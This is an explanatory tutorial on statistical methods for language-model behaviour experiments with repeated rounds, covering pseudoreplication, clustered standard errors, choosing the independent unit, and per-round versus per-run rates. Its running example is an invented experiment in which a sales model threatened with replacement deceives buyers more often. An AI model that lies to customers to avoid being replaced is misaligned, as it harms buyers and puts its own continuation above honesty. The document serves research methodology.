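# Analysing small language-model behaviour experiments with repeated rounds inside runs

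## Runs, rounds and why rounds in one run are not independent

A language model is a program that writes text one piece at a time, with each piece depending on all the text before it. Researchers who study whether such models lie, cheat or cooperate, or how they behave in other ways, often let a model act over many turns of a game or conversation. Starting a new game takes time and money, while an extra turn adds little of either, so small experiments tend to have few games and many turns. Five games of 20 turns give 100 observations, but these hold less information than 100 turns from 100 separate games would, because turns from one game share a history and tend to resemble each other. An analysis that treats them as independent can make weak evidence look very strong.

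The t-test, the textbook method for comparing two averages, is a sound and simple analysis once you reduce each game to a single number and run the test on those numbers. Running it on individual turns is a mistake.

### Terms

A round is one repeated occasion on which the behaviour can occur, such as a turn, a message or a decision. A run is one complete execution of the experiment, made up of one or more rounds, and it starts from a fresh context that holds only the instructions. A condition is the version of the experiment (the prompt, the model, the incentive) to which the experimenter assigns a run. A cluster is a group of observations that may be correlated with each other; here it is usually a run.

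Repeating a whole experiment will give a slightly different rate the second time. The standard error estimates the standard deviation of the measured rate over many such repetitions. For a rate p from n independent yes-or-no observations, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), so a rate of 35% in 100 independent rounds has a standard error of 4.8 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range around the estimate, calculated so that 95% of the ranges from many repetitions would contain the true value. With plenty of data, it extends about two standard errors to each side.

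A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the conditions did not really differ. Researchers commonly take a p-value below 0.05 as a sign of a real difference. With this threshold, the false-positive rate is 5%, meaning the test will declare a difference in one out of 20 experiments where there is none.

All of these quantities refer to repetitions of the whole experiment. Repeating it means starting new runs, not continuing the old ones for another 20 rounds.

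### An invented experiment

Suppose a language model has to sell second-hand goods to a simulated buyer. In each run it sends the buyer 20 messages, and a human grader marks each message as deceptive or not. In condition A, the model is told only to sell. In condition B, it is also told that the company will replace it if its sales total is poor. Each condition has five runs, listed here from the fewest deceptive messages to the most.

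| Condition | Deceptive rounds out of 20, run by run | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 1, 2, 7 | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| B | 1, 3, 5, 12, 14 | 35 of 100 | 35% |

The data are made up and small enough to check by hand. Applying each of the standard methods to the same ten counts makes the answers comparable.

A two-proportion z-test assumes that all rounds are independent, but rounds in one run are not. Applied to the last two columns, the test compares 10 out of 100 with 35 out of 100 by dividing the difference between the two rates by its standard error. If the conditions did not differ, the best estimate of their common rate would be 45 out of 200, or 22.5%. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.225 × 0.775 × (1/100 + 1/100)) = 0.059, so z = 0.25/0.059 = 4.2 and the p-value is about 0.00002. Under the same assumption of independence, the 95% confidence interval for the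 difference is 14 to 36 percentage points. If the rounds were independent, these figures would be strong evidence that the threat of replacement makes the model more deceptive.

But the calculation uses only the total counts, not how the deceptive rounds are spread across runs. If every run in B had contained exactly 7 deceptive rounds and every run in A exactly 2, z would be 4.2. It would also be 4.2 if one run in B had been deceptive in every round, a second in 15 rounds, and the other three in none, though few people would find those two results equally convincing.

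The actual table is closer to the lopsided case. Two runs account for 26 of B's 35 deceptive rounds, and the other three have 9 in 60, a rate of 15%. In A, a single run accounts for 7 of the 10. If each round in B had an independent 35% chance of deception, the counts per run would cluster around 7 with a standard deviation of 2.1, but their actual standard deviation is 5.7. A count of 1 or lower should occur in about two runs out of a thousand, and so should a count of 14 or higher, yet B's five runs include one of each. The z-test's assumption that rounds are independent therefore fails for these data. The intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that lies between runs, measures the size of this failure. A t-test on the ten run rates gives a p-value of about 0.12.

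The rate in B is three and a half times the rate in A, and the threat may well have a real effect of that size, but ten runs with this much spread are too few to tell. The second p-value therefore does not show that the threat has no effect.

### How rounds in one run come to resemble each other

In the first round, the program that conducts the experiment sends the model its instructions and the buyer's opening line, and the model returns a message. In the second round, the program sends the same text again, followed by the model's first message and the buyer's reply. The model typically has no memory of the conversation beyond this transcript. By round 20, the input contains 19 of the model's own earlier messages.

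A model trained to continue text plausibly will tend to continue in the same vein. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of language-model research in psychology, Lin (2027) calls this a pressure towards coherence, in which earlier replies enter the context and influence later ones. If an accident of wording tips the first reply one way, the consistency that follows comes from how the model generates text, and Lin warns against reading it as evidence of a stable trait. Fourteen deceptive messages from the seller in one run may therefore reflect a single early accident.

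What the model writes in one round also limits its choices in later rounds. Suppose the model is selling a bicycle and claims in round 2 that the bicycle has never been in an accident. When asked about the bent fork in round 6, the model must either lie again or confess. It would not face that choice if it had mentioned the accident in round 2. One decision therefore affects several rounds, even if the model has no general tendency to repeat itself.

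A buyer program that responds to what it reads can also make later rounds depend on earlier ones. It may ask more questions after a vague answer, giving the seller more chances to deceive, or stop asking if it trusts the seller. With identical instructions, one run can settle into evasion and suspicion while another settles into a quick, friendly sale. Rounds are also linked in games with money, stock or territory, since a bad position in round 5 carries over into round 6.

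Runs first diverge mostly by chance. At each step, a language model produces probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software usually draws from them at random, which is called sampling. Two runs with the same prompt can therefore differ in their first sentence. Experimenters often also change the setup between runs, for example by varying the item for sale or the buyer, and these differences too last for all 20 rounds.

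Dependence can also make rounds in a run less alike. A model might follow a lie with a scrupulously honest message, and Lin notes that recent turns can overshadow earlier ones until a model contradicts itself. If rounds in a run tended to offset each other, runs would differ less than they would with independent rounds, and the z-test would be too cautious. In the invented data, runs differ much more than chance would explain, so the resemblance between rounds in the same run outweighs any offsetting.

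### Lasting differences and carry-over

Two things can produce a table like the one above. The first is a lasting difference between runs. If the bicycle has a hidden defect in one run but not in another, deception is likely in every round of the first run and unlikely in every round of the second. Rounds 1 and 20 are then as strongly related as rounds 1 and 2, and shuffling the rounds within a run would change nothing.

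In the other case, all runs start out the same, but each round influences the next. Suppose that a deceptive message follows a deceptive one 80% of the time and an honest one 11% of the time. Over a long run, the rate of deceptive messages settles near 35%, as in condition B. The correlation between neighbouring rounds is 0.80 − 0.11 = 0.69, and between rounds ten apart it is 0.69¹⁰, or about 0.02. The influence fades, but it still makes short runs differ widely. Over 20 rounds, the number of deceptive messages per run would have a standard deviation of about 4.7, compared with 2.1 if rounds were independent, even though no run has a lasting tendency of its own.

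When comparing A with B, 20 rounds from one run give less information than 20 independent rounds, whether each round influences the next or the whole run differs from other runs in some lasting way. The two cases differ in how much longer runs help. If the influence of one round on the next fades, a run of 200 rounds contains many nearly separate stretches of behaviour. If the difference is lasting, the extra 180 rounds mostly repeat measurements of the same peculiarity. The two cases also support different explanations of the behaviour, and transcripts alone seldom show which is correct. For example, a run that is deceptive in both halves fits either explanation.

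An experimenter can separate the two by writing the early rounds herself and varying that history while holding everything else fixed. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a deliberately simple task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. On every turn it gets one word and must add that word's number to a running total and report the new total.

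A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake did not automatically make later turns incorrect. All but the two smallest models were close to perfect on the first turn, but even the best of them, the 32-billion-parameter version of the open model Qwen3, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant and independent 99% chance of success on each turn would take about 69 turns to make a mistake in half of its runs.

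Accuracy on single turns fell as the runs went on. The growing length of the input might have caused this, since models often do worse on long inputs, or the models' own mistakes in the transcript might have led to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' past answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, which is the effect of length. Accuracy dropped further as they raised the share of errors in a history of the same length, an effect they call self-conditioning. This isolates carry-over between rounds, because the experimenters set the earlier answers and could compare different histories at the same turn. They used 100 runs for each of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models and 20 to 50 for larger, more expensive ones.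 Each run contributed one answer at turn 100, so these sample sizes are counts of runs.

Three larger models, each with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3), were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a clean history but also got worse as the injected errors increased. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model performed better when shown only its most recent turns, as one would expect if errors spread through the transcript.

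The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with "thinking" switched on, which write out their reasoning before they answer and have it removed from the transcript afterwards. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Self-conditioning therefore occurs in some models in some settings, and nobody can assume it for a new one without measuring it. Addition errors are also very different from deception. The experiment shows that what a model did in earlier rounds can by itself change what it does later, but it does not establish how strong that influence is for any particular behaviour.

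Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in more realistic tasks by reading annotated model failures on three benchmarks. They judged that roughly 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world) and 33% on WebShop (online shopping) resembled this pattern, in which the model repeats earlier mistakes until the attempt fails. This evidence is much weaker. They concede that the correctness of a single step is subjective in these tasks, and because they did not control the history, a repeated mistake could equally come from a lasting feature of the run, such as a task that the model cannot do.

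### Pseudoreplication

Ecologists faced this problem long before language models existed, with ponds and fields in place of runs. Hurlbert (1984) named it in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*. Pseudoreplication means treating correlated observations from one experimental unit as if they came from independent units. The experimental unit is whatever the experimenter assigns a condition to, which in the sales experiment is the run. Hurlbert reviewed 176 field experiments, most of them from the late 1970s, and found pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used statistical tests.

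One of his examples shows why collecting more data from the same units can make false positives more common. A researcher wants to know whether a herbicide affects the beetles in a field, and we assume that it doesn't. The researcher splits the field into halves that look identical but have true densities of 52 and 50 beetles per square metre, sprays one half, takes samples from both and runs a t-test at the 5% level. The false-positive rate is 6% with 3 samples from each half, 16% with 30, 42% with 100 and 88% with 300. With more samples, the t-test is more likely to detect the real difference between the halves, which the researcher wrongly attributes to the herbicide. If the researcher instead sprays small plots chosen at random across the whole field and takes one sample from each plot, the false-positive rate stays at 5% however many plots there are.

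Comparing one long run in condition A with one long run in condition B has the same defect as the split field. Any two runs differ somewhat, and with enough rounds a test will detect that difference even if the conditions have no effect.

The z-test on the sales data is an example of what Hurlbert calls sacrificial pseudoreplication, in which the analyst pools observations from several units per condition and so loses the information about how much the units vary. His illustration is close to the invented data. A researcher traps voles on four plots, two with foxes and two without, to see whether foxes affect the sex ratio. One pair of plots has 63% and 56% males, and the other has 60% and 43%. Pooling the animals within each pair gives 61% against 44%, and a chi-square test, which for two proportions is equivalent to the z-test, finds the difference significant at the 5% level. Yet three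 of the four plots nearly agree, and the result comes almost entirely from the plot with 43% males, which happened to yield 227 of the 303 voles. Hurlbert's remedy is to compute a figure for each plot and apply a t-test or a U-test (a similar test based on ranks) to those figures. With only two plots on each side, such a test has little chance of detecting a difference, though he says it will not mislead.

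He does not object to taking many measurements from each unit. They give a more precise value for that unit, which makes the whole experiment more sensitive. Twenty rounds provide more information about a run than two rounds do, but they do not increase the number of runs.

Schank and Koehnle, in *Pseudoreplication is a pseudoproblem*, grant that the idea of pseudoreplication drew attention to important concerns, but complain that it had received very little critical analysis despite its influence over which papers and proposals get accepted. Twenty years after his original review, Hurlbert himself pointed out that valid tests exist for certain kinds of experiment without replicated treatments. These are reasons not to treat the label "pseudoreplication" as proof that an analysis is invalid. They do not justify the z-test on the sales data, whose standard error is correct only if the 200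 rounds are independent.

Sometimes there is only one unit per condition and nothing to pool. In *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, Wang and Ma (2026) trained the small model GPT-2 once on simple English sentences and once on the same sentences in reverse. The final loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word, was 0.83 for ordinary English and 1.81 for reversed English. Each training step has its own loss, and Wang and Ma applied a t-test across the steps as an exploratory supplement. Training steps are not rounds of behaviour, but they raise the same problem. Hurlbert calls it temporal pseudoreplication when an analyst counts successive measurements from a single unit as replicates. Wang and Ma avoid this error by cautioning that the steps are not independent observations, that one run per condition rules out formal inference, and that a firm conclusion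 would need at least five runs of each. The gap between 0.83 and 1.81 is large and may well be real, but the steps within these two runs cannot show how much the final loss would vary between runs of the same condition.

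## Deciding what counts as an independent observation

In Wang and Ma's experiment, the independent unit was easy to identify because each condition had a single training run. Most experiments on model behaviour have several possible units. A researcher might have 20 messages in each run, two agents per run, ten runs of each prompt and three models, and could put any of these counts into the formula for a standard error. The right count depends on how she assigns the conditions and what she wants to claim, so she can choose it before collecting any data.

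### A procedure

The first step is to list every level at which the data repeat, from smallest to largest. These are typically the round, the agent (if a run has more than one), the run, the prompt or scenario, the model and the training seed. A scenario is the situation the prompt describes, such as selling a particular bicycle to a particular buyer. A training seed is the number that starts the random number generator used in training, and two models that differ only in this number can behave differently. Some levels are nested, as rounds are within runs, while others are crossed, which means that neither sits inside the other. For example, models and scenarios are crossed when three models all face the same ten scenarios, and results can then resemble each other because they share a model or a scenario.

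The next step is to mark the level at which you assigned the condition. In the sales experiment, that level is the run. If the conditions are two training methods, it is the trained model. If you train only one model with each method, you have one unit per condition, as in Wang and Ma's experiment, even if you run a thousand conversations with each model.

Observations below the level of assignment cannot count as independent units. The unit may need to be larger than the unit of assignment, depending on the claim, so the last step is to state the claim and the population it covers. "The threat makes this model more deceptive when it sells this bicycle" covers all possible runs of one scenario, while "The threat makes this model more deceptive in sales conversations" covers a large population of scenarios, of which the experiment may contain only one.

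### Sampling and assignment

Economists face the same choice when they study people grouped by state or school. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2023) asked why their field adjusts standard errors for some groupings, such as states, but not others, such as gender. They concluded that the decision should depend only on how the researcher drew the sample and assigned the treatment.

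Correlation within groups does not by itself mean that standard errors should be clustered. If a researcher draws people at random from a whole country to estimate their average income, people from the same state will have similar incomes, and a standard error clustered by state will be larger than the ordinary one. The ordinary one is still correct, because she drew each person separately. Abadie and colleagues also warn that unnecessary clustering can make confidence intervals far too wide.

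Clustering is necessary when the sample contains only some of the clusters the claim is about and the effect differs between clusters. It is also necessary when whole clusters receive the same treatment, even if the researcher sampled individuals at random. In the sales experiment, each run has one condition throughout, which is enough to make the run the unit. The correlation between rounds determines how much the clustering matters.

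Scenarios are less clear-cut. Suppose the experimenter uses ten items for sale and runs each of them in both conditions. If her claim concerns only those ten items, she has no reason to cluster by item. If it concerns second-hand sales in general, her ten items are a small sample of the clusters, which adds to the variance. In the formula of Abadie and colleagues the added variance is proportional to

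(1 − q) × Σ nₘ²(τₘ − τ)²

where q is the share of the population's clusters that the researcher sampled, nₘ is the size of cluster m, τₘ is the effect of the treatment in that cluster and τ is the average effect. The term is zero if she sampled every cluster (q = 1) or if the effect is the same in all of them. It does not matter that some items invite more deception than others in both conditions, because that difference cancels when every item appears equally often in each. If she instead sells five of the items only in A and the other five only in B, nothing cancels. She has assigned the condition to items, and the item is the unit.

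Abadie and colleagues point out that the sample contains no information about q. The researcher cannot use the data to test whether her ten items are the whole population or a few out of thousands, so she has to say which she means.

The choice can change the standard error a lot. In US census data on 2.6 million people, Abadie and colleagues compared the earnings of people with and without some college education. The standard error was 0.0012 if they ignored states and 0.0269 if they clustered by state in the usual way. Their method, which takes into account that the data include every state, gave 0.0035. This method needs many clusters, with treated and untreated people in each, so researchers can't use it to get a small standard error from five runs per condition.

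### Why 50 runs of one prompt are about one prompt

In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark called the risk of overgeneralising from a few items the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". Ball, Chen and Herley (2024) retell a thought experiment in *Can We Count on LLMs?* that Clark took from an earlier paper by Coleman. One researcher believes that people handle nouns better than verbs in some task, and another believes the opposite, but there is actually no difference. Each picks some nouns and verbs at random and tests them on a group of people. By chance, the first has picked easy nouns and the second easy verbs, so both get statistically significant results in opposite directions.

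Both results are correct for the words on the two lists. Adding participants would only have made the estimates for those words more precise, just as taking more samples from Hurlbert's two half-fields only confirmed that the halves differed. The claim is about all nouns and verbs, so it is a mistake to treat the words as fixed, as if any other list would have given the same answer. Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated such experiments and found that in extreme cases the standard tests could produce false positives at ten or more times the intended rate.

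Ball and colleagues applied the argument to GPT-4, a model since replaced by newer ones. They asked it how often the word "mango" appears in a list of mangoes and peaches, using 500 freshly generated lists for each version of the task. With 20 words in the list, GPT-4 was right 48.2% of the time when the question came before the list and 76.2% when it came after. When they kept the first wording but replaced the fruits with "airedale" and "aspidistra", accuracy fell to 29.6%. The usual 95% margin of error for the first figure is 4.4 points, so 500 trials measured accuracy on one version precisely but gave almost no information about accuracy on the others. They conclude that the usual margin is only a lower bound on the margin of error for any claim about counting in general.

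Newer work has found the same sensitivity in tasks closer to behaviour. Lin describes a 2025 study by Oh and Demberg in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" in a set of moral dilemmas reversed many of the preferences that earlier research had reported. Lin advises that researchers must often restrict a causal claim to the exact wording they used.

Suppose that run rates within a condition have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points, and that the effect of the threat varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 points. Fifty runs per condition with the bicycle alone give a standard error of 25 × √(2/50) = 5 points for the effect in that scenario. As an estimate of the average effect over all scenarios, the same result has a standard error of √(5² + 10²) = 11.2 points, and 500 runs per condition would only reduce it to 10.1. Spreading the original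 50 runs per condition evenly over ten scenarios would reduce it to √(5² + 10²/10) = 5.9 points.

### When one scenario is enough

A company about to deploy a sales agent with a particular prompt wants to know how the agent behaves with that prompt. It would use the same prompt if it repeated the experiment, so the prompt's peculiarities are part of what the company is measuring. The scenario is then a fixed unit, and only the runs are random.

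Showing that a behaviour can happen at all also doesn't require a sample of scenarios. Milička (2024) observes in *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* that research on language models usually tests claims of this kind, and that one model showing the behaviour is enough to support them. If a model that seems honest lies in 30 of 50 runs of one scenario, then it can lie, regardless of what it would do in other scenarios.

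Treating scenarios as random also raises a practical problem. Researchers usually write their scenarios rather than drawing them from a defined population, so ten scenarios represent at best the kind that the team that wrote them would write. With only three, the estimate of how much the effect varies between scenarios rests on three numbers. Forster and Dickinson also found that tests allowing for chance differences in both people and words are very conservative when the words differ little.

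I would not read these objections as a defence of broad claims from narrow experiments.

A standard error computed for one prompt can support a narrow claim about that prompt, but not the general claim that language models lie under pressure.

### Four models on three tasks

Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, faced this problem when testing a detector for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text that a model will read. Only three or four of the available tasks suited the main experiment. Running four models on three tasks would give 12 results, and Corll warns that many papers on AI agents would report this as N = 12. Corll counts tasks instead, because the four results for one task share its structure and the places where an attacker can insert instructions. Corll also argues that papers should be required to state what they count as one observation.

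The experiment therefore has three independent units for a claim about tasks in general and at most four for a claim about models in general, rather than 12 for either. Milička points out that developers train different models on similar data and train newer models partly on text from older ones, so even four may be too many. If the claim is only about these four models on these three tasks, the 12 combinations are the whole population, and the uncertainty comes from the runs within each combination.

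*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) makes the kind of declaration Corll asks for, defining a cluster as one evaluation prompt, its paraphrases and all replies to any of these. Counting each reply as independent would have inflated the sample size for one of its measurements more than a hundredfold.

### What a fresh run is a draw from

Lin writes that repeated replies to one prompt, each from a fresh context, may be independent draws from the model's output distribution for that prompt and those settings. Milička says that repeating a prompt does not give independent trials, even at a high temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is), because every trial samples the same distribution. But separate draws from one distribution are what statisticians call independent and identically distributed observations. Milička's argument works better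 as a warning about how narrow the distribution is. A thousand replies show how one model answers one prompt but, as Lin also stresses, they are not a thousand participants, because they all come from the same trained network.

Even fresh runs can share something the experimenter has overlooked. *The Randomness Floor* (2026), which measures how far models' next-word probabilities depart from pure randomness, reports a very small but statistically clear drift with the order of generation. The likely cause is the state of the hardware or its numerical precision during long experiments, and the paper recommends shuffling the order of prompts and temperatures. Unannounced updates to a commercial model could cause larger shifts. If an experimenter collects all of A on Monday and all of B on Tuesday, she has in effect assigned one day to each condition. Running A and B interleaved in random order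 prevents this.

At temperature zero the software always picks the most probable next piece of text, so 50 runs of one prompt are nearly identical. If all of them contain a lie, the formula √(p(1 − p)/n) gives a standard error of zero, but the experimenter has in effect seen only one lie. One run is enough for a claim about this prompt at temperature zero. To claim more, she has to vary the item, the wording, the buyer or the temperature. Identical results at temperature 1 are stronger evidence, because each draw could have come out differently. Even with the seller at temperature zero, runs can differ if the buyer is a second model that samples at random.

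Like temperature zero, reusing one sampling seed for every run of a prompt can produce copies of the same text. Milička recommends setting a seed so that others can reproduce the texts, but each run needs its own recorded seed.

### Pairs of runs and pairs of agents

Experimenters often use the same list of seeds in both conditions, so that the first run in A and the first run in B have the same bicycle, hidden defect and buyer. The two runs are then a matched pair. The pair is the unit of analysis, and its result is the difference between the two runs. Matching only the model's sampling seed achieves less, because the prompts differ between conditions, so the same random numbers soon select different words.

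The pairs have to come from the experiment's design. The invented sales data list each condition's runs from the fewest deceptive messages to the most. An analyst who mistook the columns for matched pairs would get differences of 1, 3, 4, 10 and 7 messages. A paired t-test on these differences gives a p-value of 0.034, compared with 0.12 for an unpaired test on the same ten runs. The paired p-value is lower because sorting matches low runs with low runs and high runs with high runs, which makes the differences look far more consistent than they are.

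When two agents play one game, each reacts to the other, so their records are not independent. Suppose both agents receive the same condition and their deception scores have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is (1 + r)/2 times that of a single score, but an analyst who treats the scores as independent will use 1/2. If r = 0.6, the true variance is 1.6 times what the analyst calculates. The independent observation is therefore the game, scored as the average of its two agents' scores.

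If only one of the two agents receives the threat, each game gives a difference between the two agents' scores. The variance of this difference is 2(1 − r) times that of a single score, so a positive correlation now makes the comparison more precise. But the difference needs careful interpretation, because the unthreatened agent may behave differently when its opponent is threatened.

In self-play, one model plays both sides, and the software may save a record for each side, so 50 games produce 100 records. If each game has one winner, it adds one win and one loss, and the model's win rate is 50% however it plays. The formula for 100 independent records gives this win rate a standard error of 5 percentage points, although it cannot vary. For cooperation rates, the same formula understates the standard error when the two sides tend to make the same choice. If they always do, the second record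 repeats the first, and the true standard error is 1.4 times the calculated one.

### Conditions that change within a run

An experimenter may introduce the threat at round 11 and compare the rounds before and after it, so that each run supplies one difference. But later rounds can differ from earlier ones without any threat, as they did in Sinha and colleagues' addition task, where accuracy fell as the input grew longer. So she also needs runs, chosen at random, that continue without the threat. She can then compare the change in the two groups, with the run again as the unit of assignment.

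She could also toss a coin before every round. In the framework of Abadie and colleagues, random assignment within clusters is not in itself a reason to cluster. However, they assume that each unit's outcome depends only on its own treatment. Rounds violate this assumption, because a lie the model tells under threat in round 4 is still in the transcript in round 5. Analysing one difference per run is safer, though it does not remove the carry-over from the estimate.

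She can avoid carry-over between conditions by saving the transcript after round 10 and continuing it several times from there, with the threat in some continuations and without it in others. Because all continuations of a transcript share the same first ten rounds, each saved transcript counts as one independent observation for a claim about sales conversations in this scenario, however many times she continues it.

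### The unit in common designs

| Design | What the claim is about | Independent unit |
|---|---|---|
| One scenario, many fresh runs per condition | This model in this scenario | Run |
| Several scenarios, each in both conditions | This model in these scenarios | Run, compared within its scenario |
| Several scenarios, each in both conditions | This model in scenarios of this kind | Scenario |
| Different scenarios in each condition | This model in scenarios of this kind | Scenario |
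| Four models on three tasks | Tasks of this kind | Task (three units) |
| Two training methods | The methods | Trained model |
| Two agents in a game, both in the same condition | Games between such agents | Game |
| Two agents in a game, in different conditions | Games between such agents | Game, with one difference each |
| Self-play with two records per game | This model against itself | Game |
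| Same environment seeds in both conditions | This model in such environments | Matched pair of runs |
| Repeats at temperature zero with nothing else random | Prompts of this kind | Distinct prompt |
| Condition changes partway through some runs | This model in this scenario | Run, with one change each |
| Several continuations of each saved transcript | This model in this scenario | Saved transcript |

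## Choosing between a per-round rate and a per-run rate

After choosing the run as the independent unit, the analyst still has to decide what to measure in each run. In condition A of the sales experiment, the model deceived the buyer in 10% of its messages, but three of the five runs (60%) contained at least one deceptive message. Both figures are correct, but they measure different things, and the gap between them depends on how long the runs are and how the behaviour is spread across them.

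### Four rates

Suppose there are k runs, and the behaviour occurs in yᵢ of the mᵢ rounds in run i. For the last rate below, nₜ is the number of runs that reach round t without the behaviour having occurred, and dₜ is the number of those in which it occurs in round t.

| Rate | Formula | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled per-round rate | Σyᵢ / Σmᵢ | How often does the behaviour occur per action? |
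| Run-averaged rate | (1/k) × Σ(yᵢ/mᵢ) | How often does it occur in a typical run? |
| Any-occurrence rate | (number of runs with yᵢ ≥ 1) / k | How likely is one deployment to contain it? |
| Hazard in round t | dₜ / nₜ | If it has not happened yet, how likely is it to start now? |

If a company's sales agent sends a million messages a month, the expected number of deceptive ones is the pooled rate times a million. The any-occurrence rate suits a company that would lose a contract over a single lie, because a second lie in the same conversation would add little harm. A supervisor who can read only part of each conversation needs the hazard to decide which part to read.

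Every run in the sales experiment has 20 rounds, so the pooled and run-averaged rates are equal, at 10% in A and 35% in B. "Typical" here means average, which can differ from the rate in most runs. The median run in B, for example, has a rate of 25%. The any-occurrence rates are 60% in A and 100% in B. A hazard can't be calculated because the data do not record which messages in a run were deceptive.

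An any-occurrence rate does not measure how much of the behaviour a run contains, so the run in B with one deceptive message counts the same as the run with 14. The rate also magnifies grading errors. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of honest messages as deceptive, a perfectly honest model will seem to deceive in 1% of rounds but in 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18% of 20-round runs.

### From rounds to runs

If the behaviour has the same probability p in every round and the rounds are independent, a run of m rounds escapes it with probability (1 − p)ᵐ. The any-occurrence rate is then

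1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If each round independently has a 10% chance of showing the behaviour, the any-occurrence rate (the share of runs that show it at least once) is 1 − 0.9²⁰ = 88% for 20-round runs. If half the runs never show the behaviour and the other half show it in 20% of rounds, the per-round rate is still 10%, but the any-occurrence rate is 0.5 × (1 − 0.8²⁰) = 49%. Two models with the same per-round rate can therefore differ greatly in how many deployments go wrong.

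The more similar the rounds within a run are, the further the any-occurrence rate falls below the value from the formula. Condition A fits this pattern, with an observed rate of 60% against the formula's 88%, but five runs are weak evidence. If the true rate were 88%, there would still be about a one-in-nine chance of seeing the behaviour in three or fewer of five runs.

The formula is just as unreliable for estimating the per-round rate from the per-run rate. If an analyst knows only that 49% of 20-round runs showed the behaviour, solving the formula for p gives 3.4% per round, but the true rate in the example is 10%.

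Any-occurrence rates also rise with the length of the run. If the behaviour has an independent 5% chance of occurring in each round, it occurs in 40% of 10-round runs and 87% of 40-round runs. Someone who tested one model for 10 rounds and another for 40 could wrongly conclude that the second was about twice as prone to the behaviour. An any-occurrence rate therefore needs a stated number of rounds, and a comparison needs the same number for each model, for example the first 10 rounds of every run.

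Extrapolating from a short test to a longer deployment is also risky. In the example where half the runs never misbehave, 45% of 10-round runs show the behaviour. Extrapolating to 40 rounds as if the rounds were independent gives 1 − 0.55⁴ = 91%, but the true value is 50%, because half the runs never misbehave, however long they last. An experimenter who wants the rate for 40-round deployments should test 40-round runs.

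### Unequal run lengths

Suppose one run has 8 deceptive messages out of 10 and another has 4 out of 40. The pooled rate is 12/50 = 24%. The run-averaged rate is the mean of 80% and 10%, which is 45%. The pooled rate is lower because it gives the long run, which has a lower rate of deception, four times the weight of the short one.

Medical statisticians meet the same problem in cluster-randomised trials, which assign whole hospitals, schools or villages to a treatment. Kahan, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Estimands in cluster-randomized trials*, describe it in terms of the estimand, the quantity a study aims to measure. They give a hypothetical trial with three clusters of 10 people, in which the treatment has an effect of 5, and three clusters of 100 people, in which it has an effect of 1. The average effect is 1.4 over people and 3 over clusters. These averages correspond to the pooled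 and run-averaged rates, with rounds in place of people and runs in place of clusters.

The per-round and per-run rates of deception agree if long and short runs have the same rate, however much their lengths vary. They differ when run length is linked to behaviour, which statisticians call informative cluster size. Kahan and colleagues distinguish a link with the outcome from a link with the effect of the treatment. If long runs are more honest than short ones, but the threat adds 25 percentage points of deception to both, the average effect is 25 points whether one averages over rounds or runs. The two average effects differ only if the threat has a different effect in long runs than in short ones. This holds for differences between rates, but an odds ratio, which compares the odds of the behaviour in two conditions, can change with the weighting even if the difference in rates is the same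 in long and short runs.

*Informative cluster size in cluster-randomised trials* (Kahan, Li and colleagues, 2023) compares patient-average and hospital-average estimates in a real trial of blood transfusion policies in six hospitals, which contributed between 91 and 201 patients each. The two estimates differed by more than 10% for 5 of 17 outcomes. On one score of patients' health, the estimated benefit was 4.15 points averaged over patients and 2.84 averaged over hospitals. These differences are only suggestive, because estimates from six hospitals are very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 4.15-point benefit runs from −3.4 to 11.7. But the largest hospital had only about twice as many patients as the smallest, and runs of a language-model experiment often differ in length by far more than that.

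In experiments with language models, the condition itself can change a run's length, because length often depends on what the model does. In the invented trial of six clusters, by contrast, each cluster keeps its size whichever treatment it receives. For example, suppose half of all sales runs are ruthless, with 80% deceptive messages, and half are cautious, with 10%. In condition A, every run lasts 20 rounds, and both the pooled and the run-averaged rate are 45%. In condition B, the model deceives at the same rate in each type of run, but ruthless runs end in a sale after 10 rounds and cautious ones last 40. The run-averaged rate is still 45%, but the pooled rate drops to 24%. A reader who saw only the pooled rates would think that condition B had nearly halved the model's tendency to deceive.

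The run-averaged rate can also be misleading when runs differ in length. Suppose a model deceives in the first five rounds and is honest from then on. Its rate is 50% in a 10-round run and 25% in a 20-round run, so a condition that shortens runs will raise the run-averaged rate without changing how the model behaves in any given round. Comparing only the first 10 rounds of every run removes this effect, if every run lasts at least 10 rounds.

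The right weighting depends on the purpose of the experiment. Kahan and colleagues recommend averaging over patients when a hospital policy is meant to reduce deaths, since the number of deaths depends on how many patients each hospital treats. When a programme is meant to change how doctors prescribe antibiotics, the average over doctors may also be of interest. Similarly, a company that wants to know how many of its customers' messages will be deceptive should pool the rounds from all runs, while a researcher who wants to know how the model behaves in an average negotiation should average over runs.

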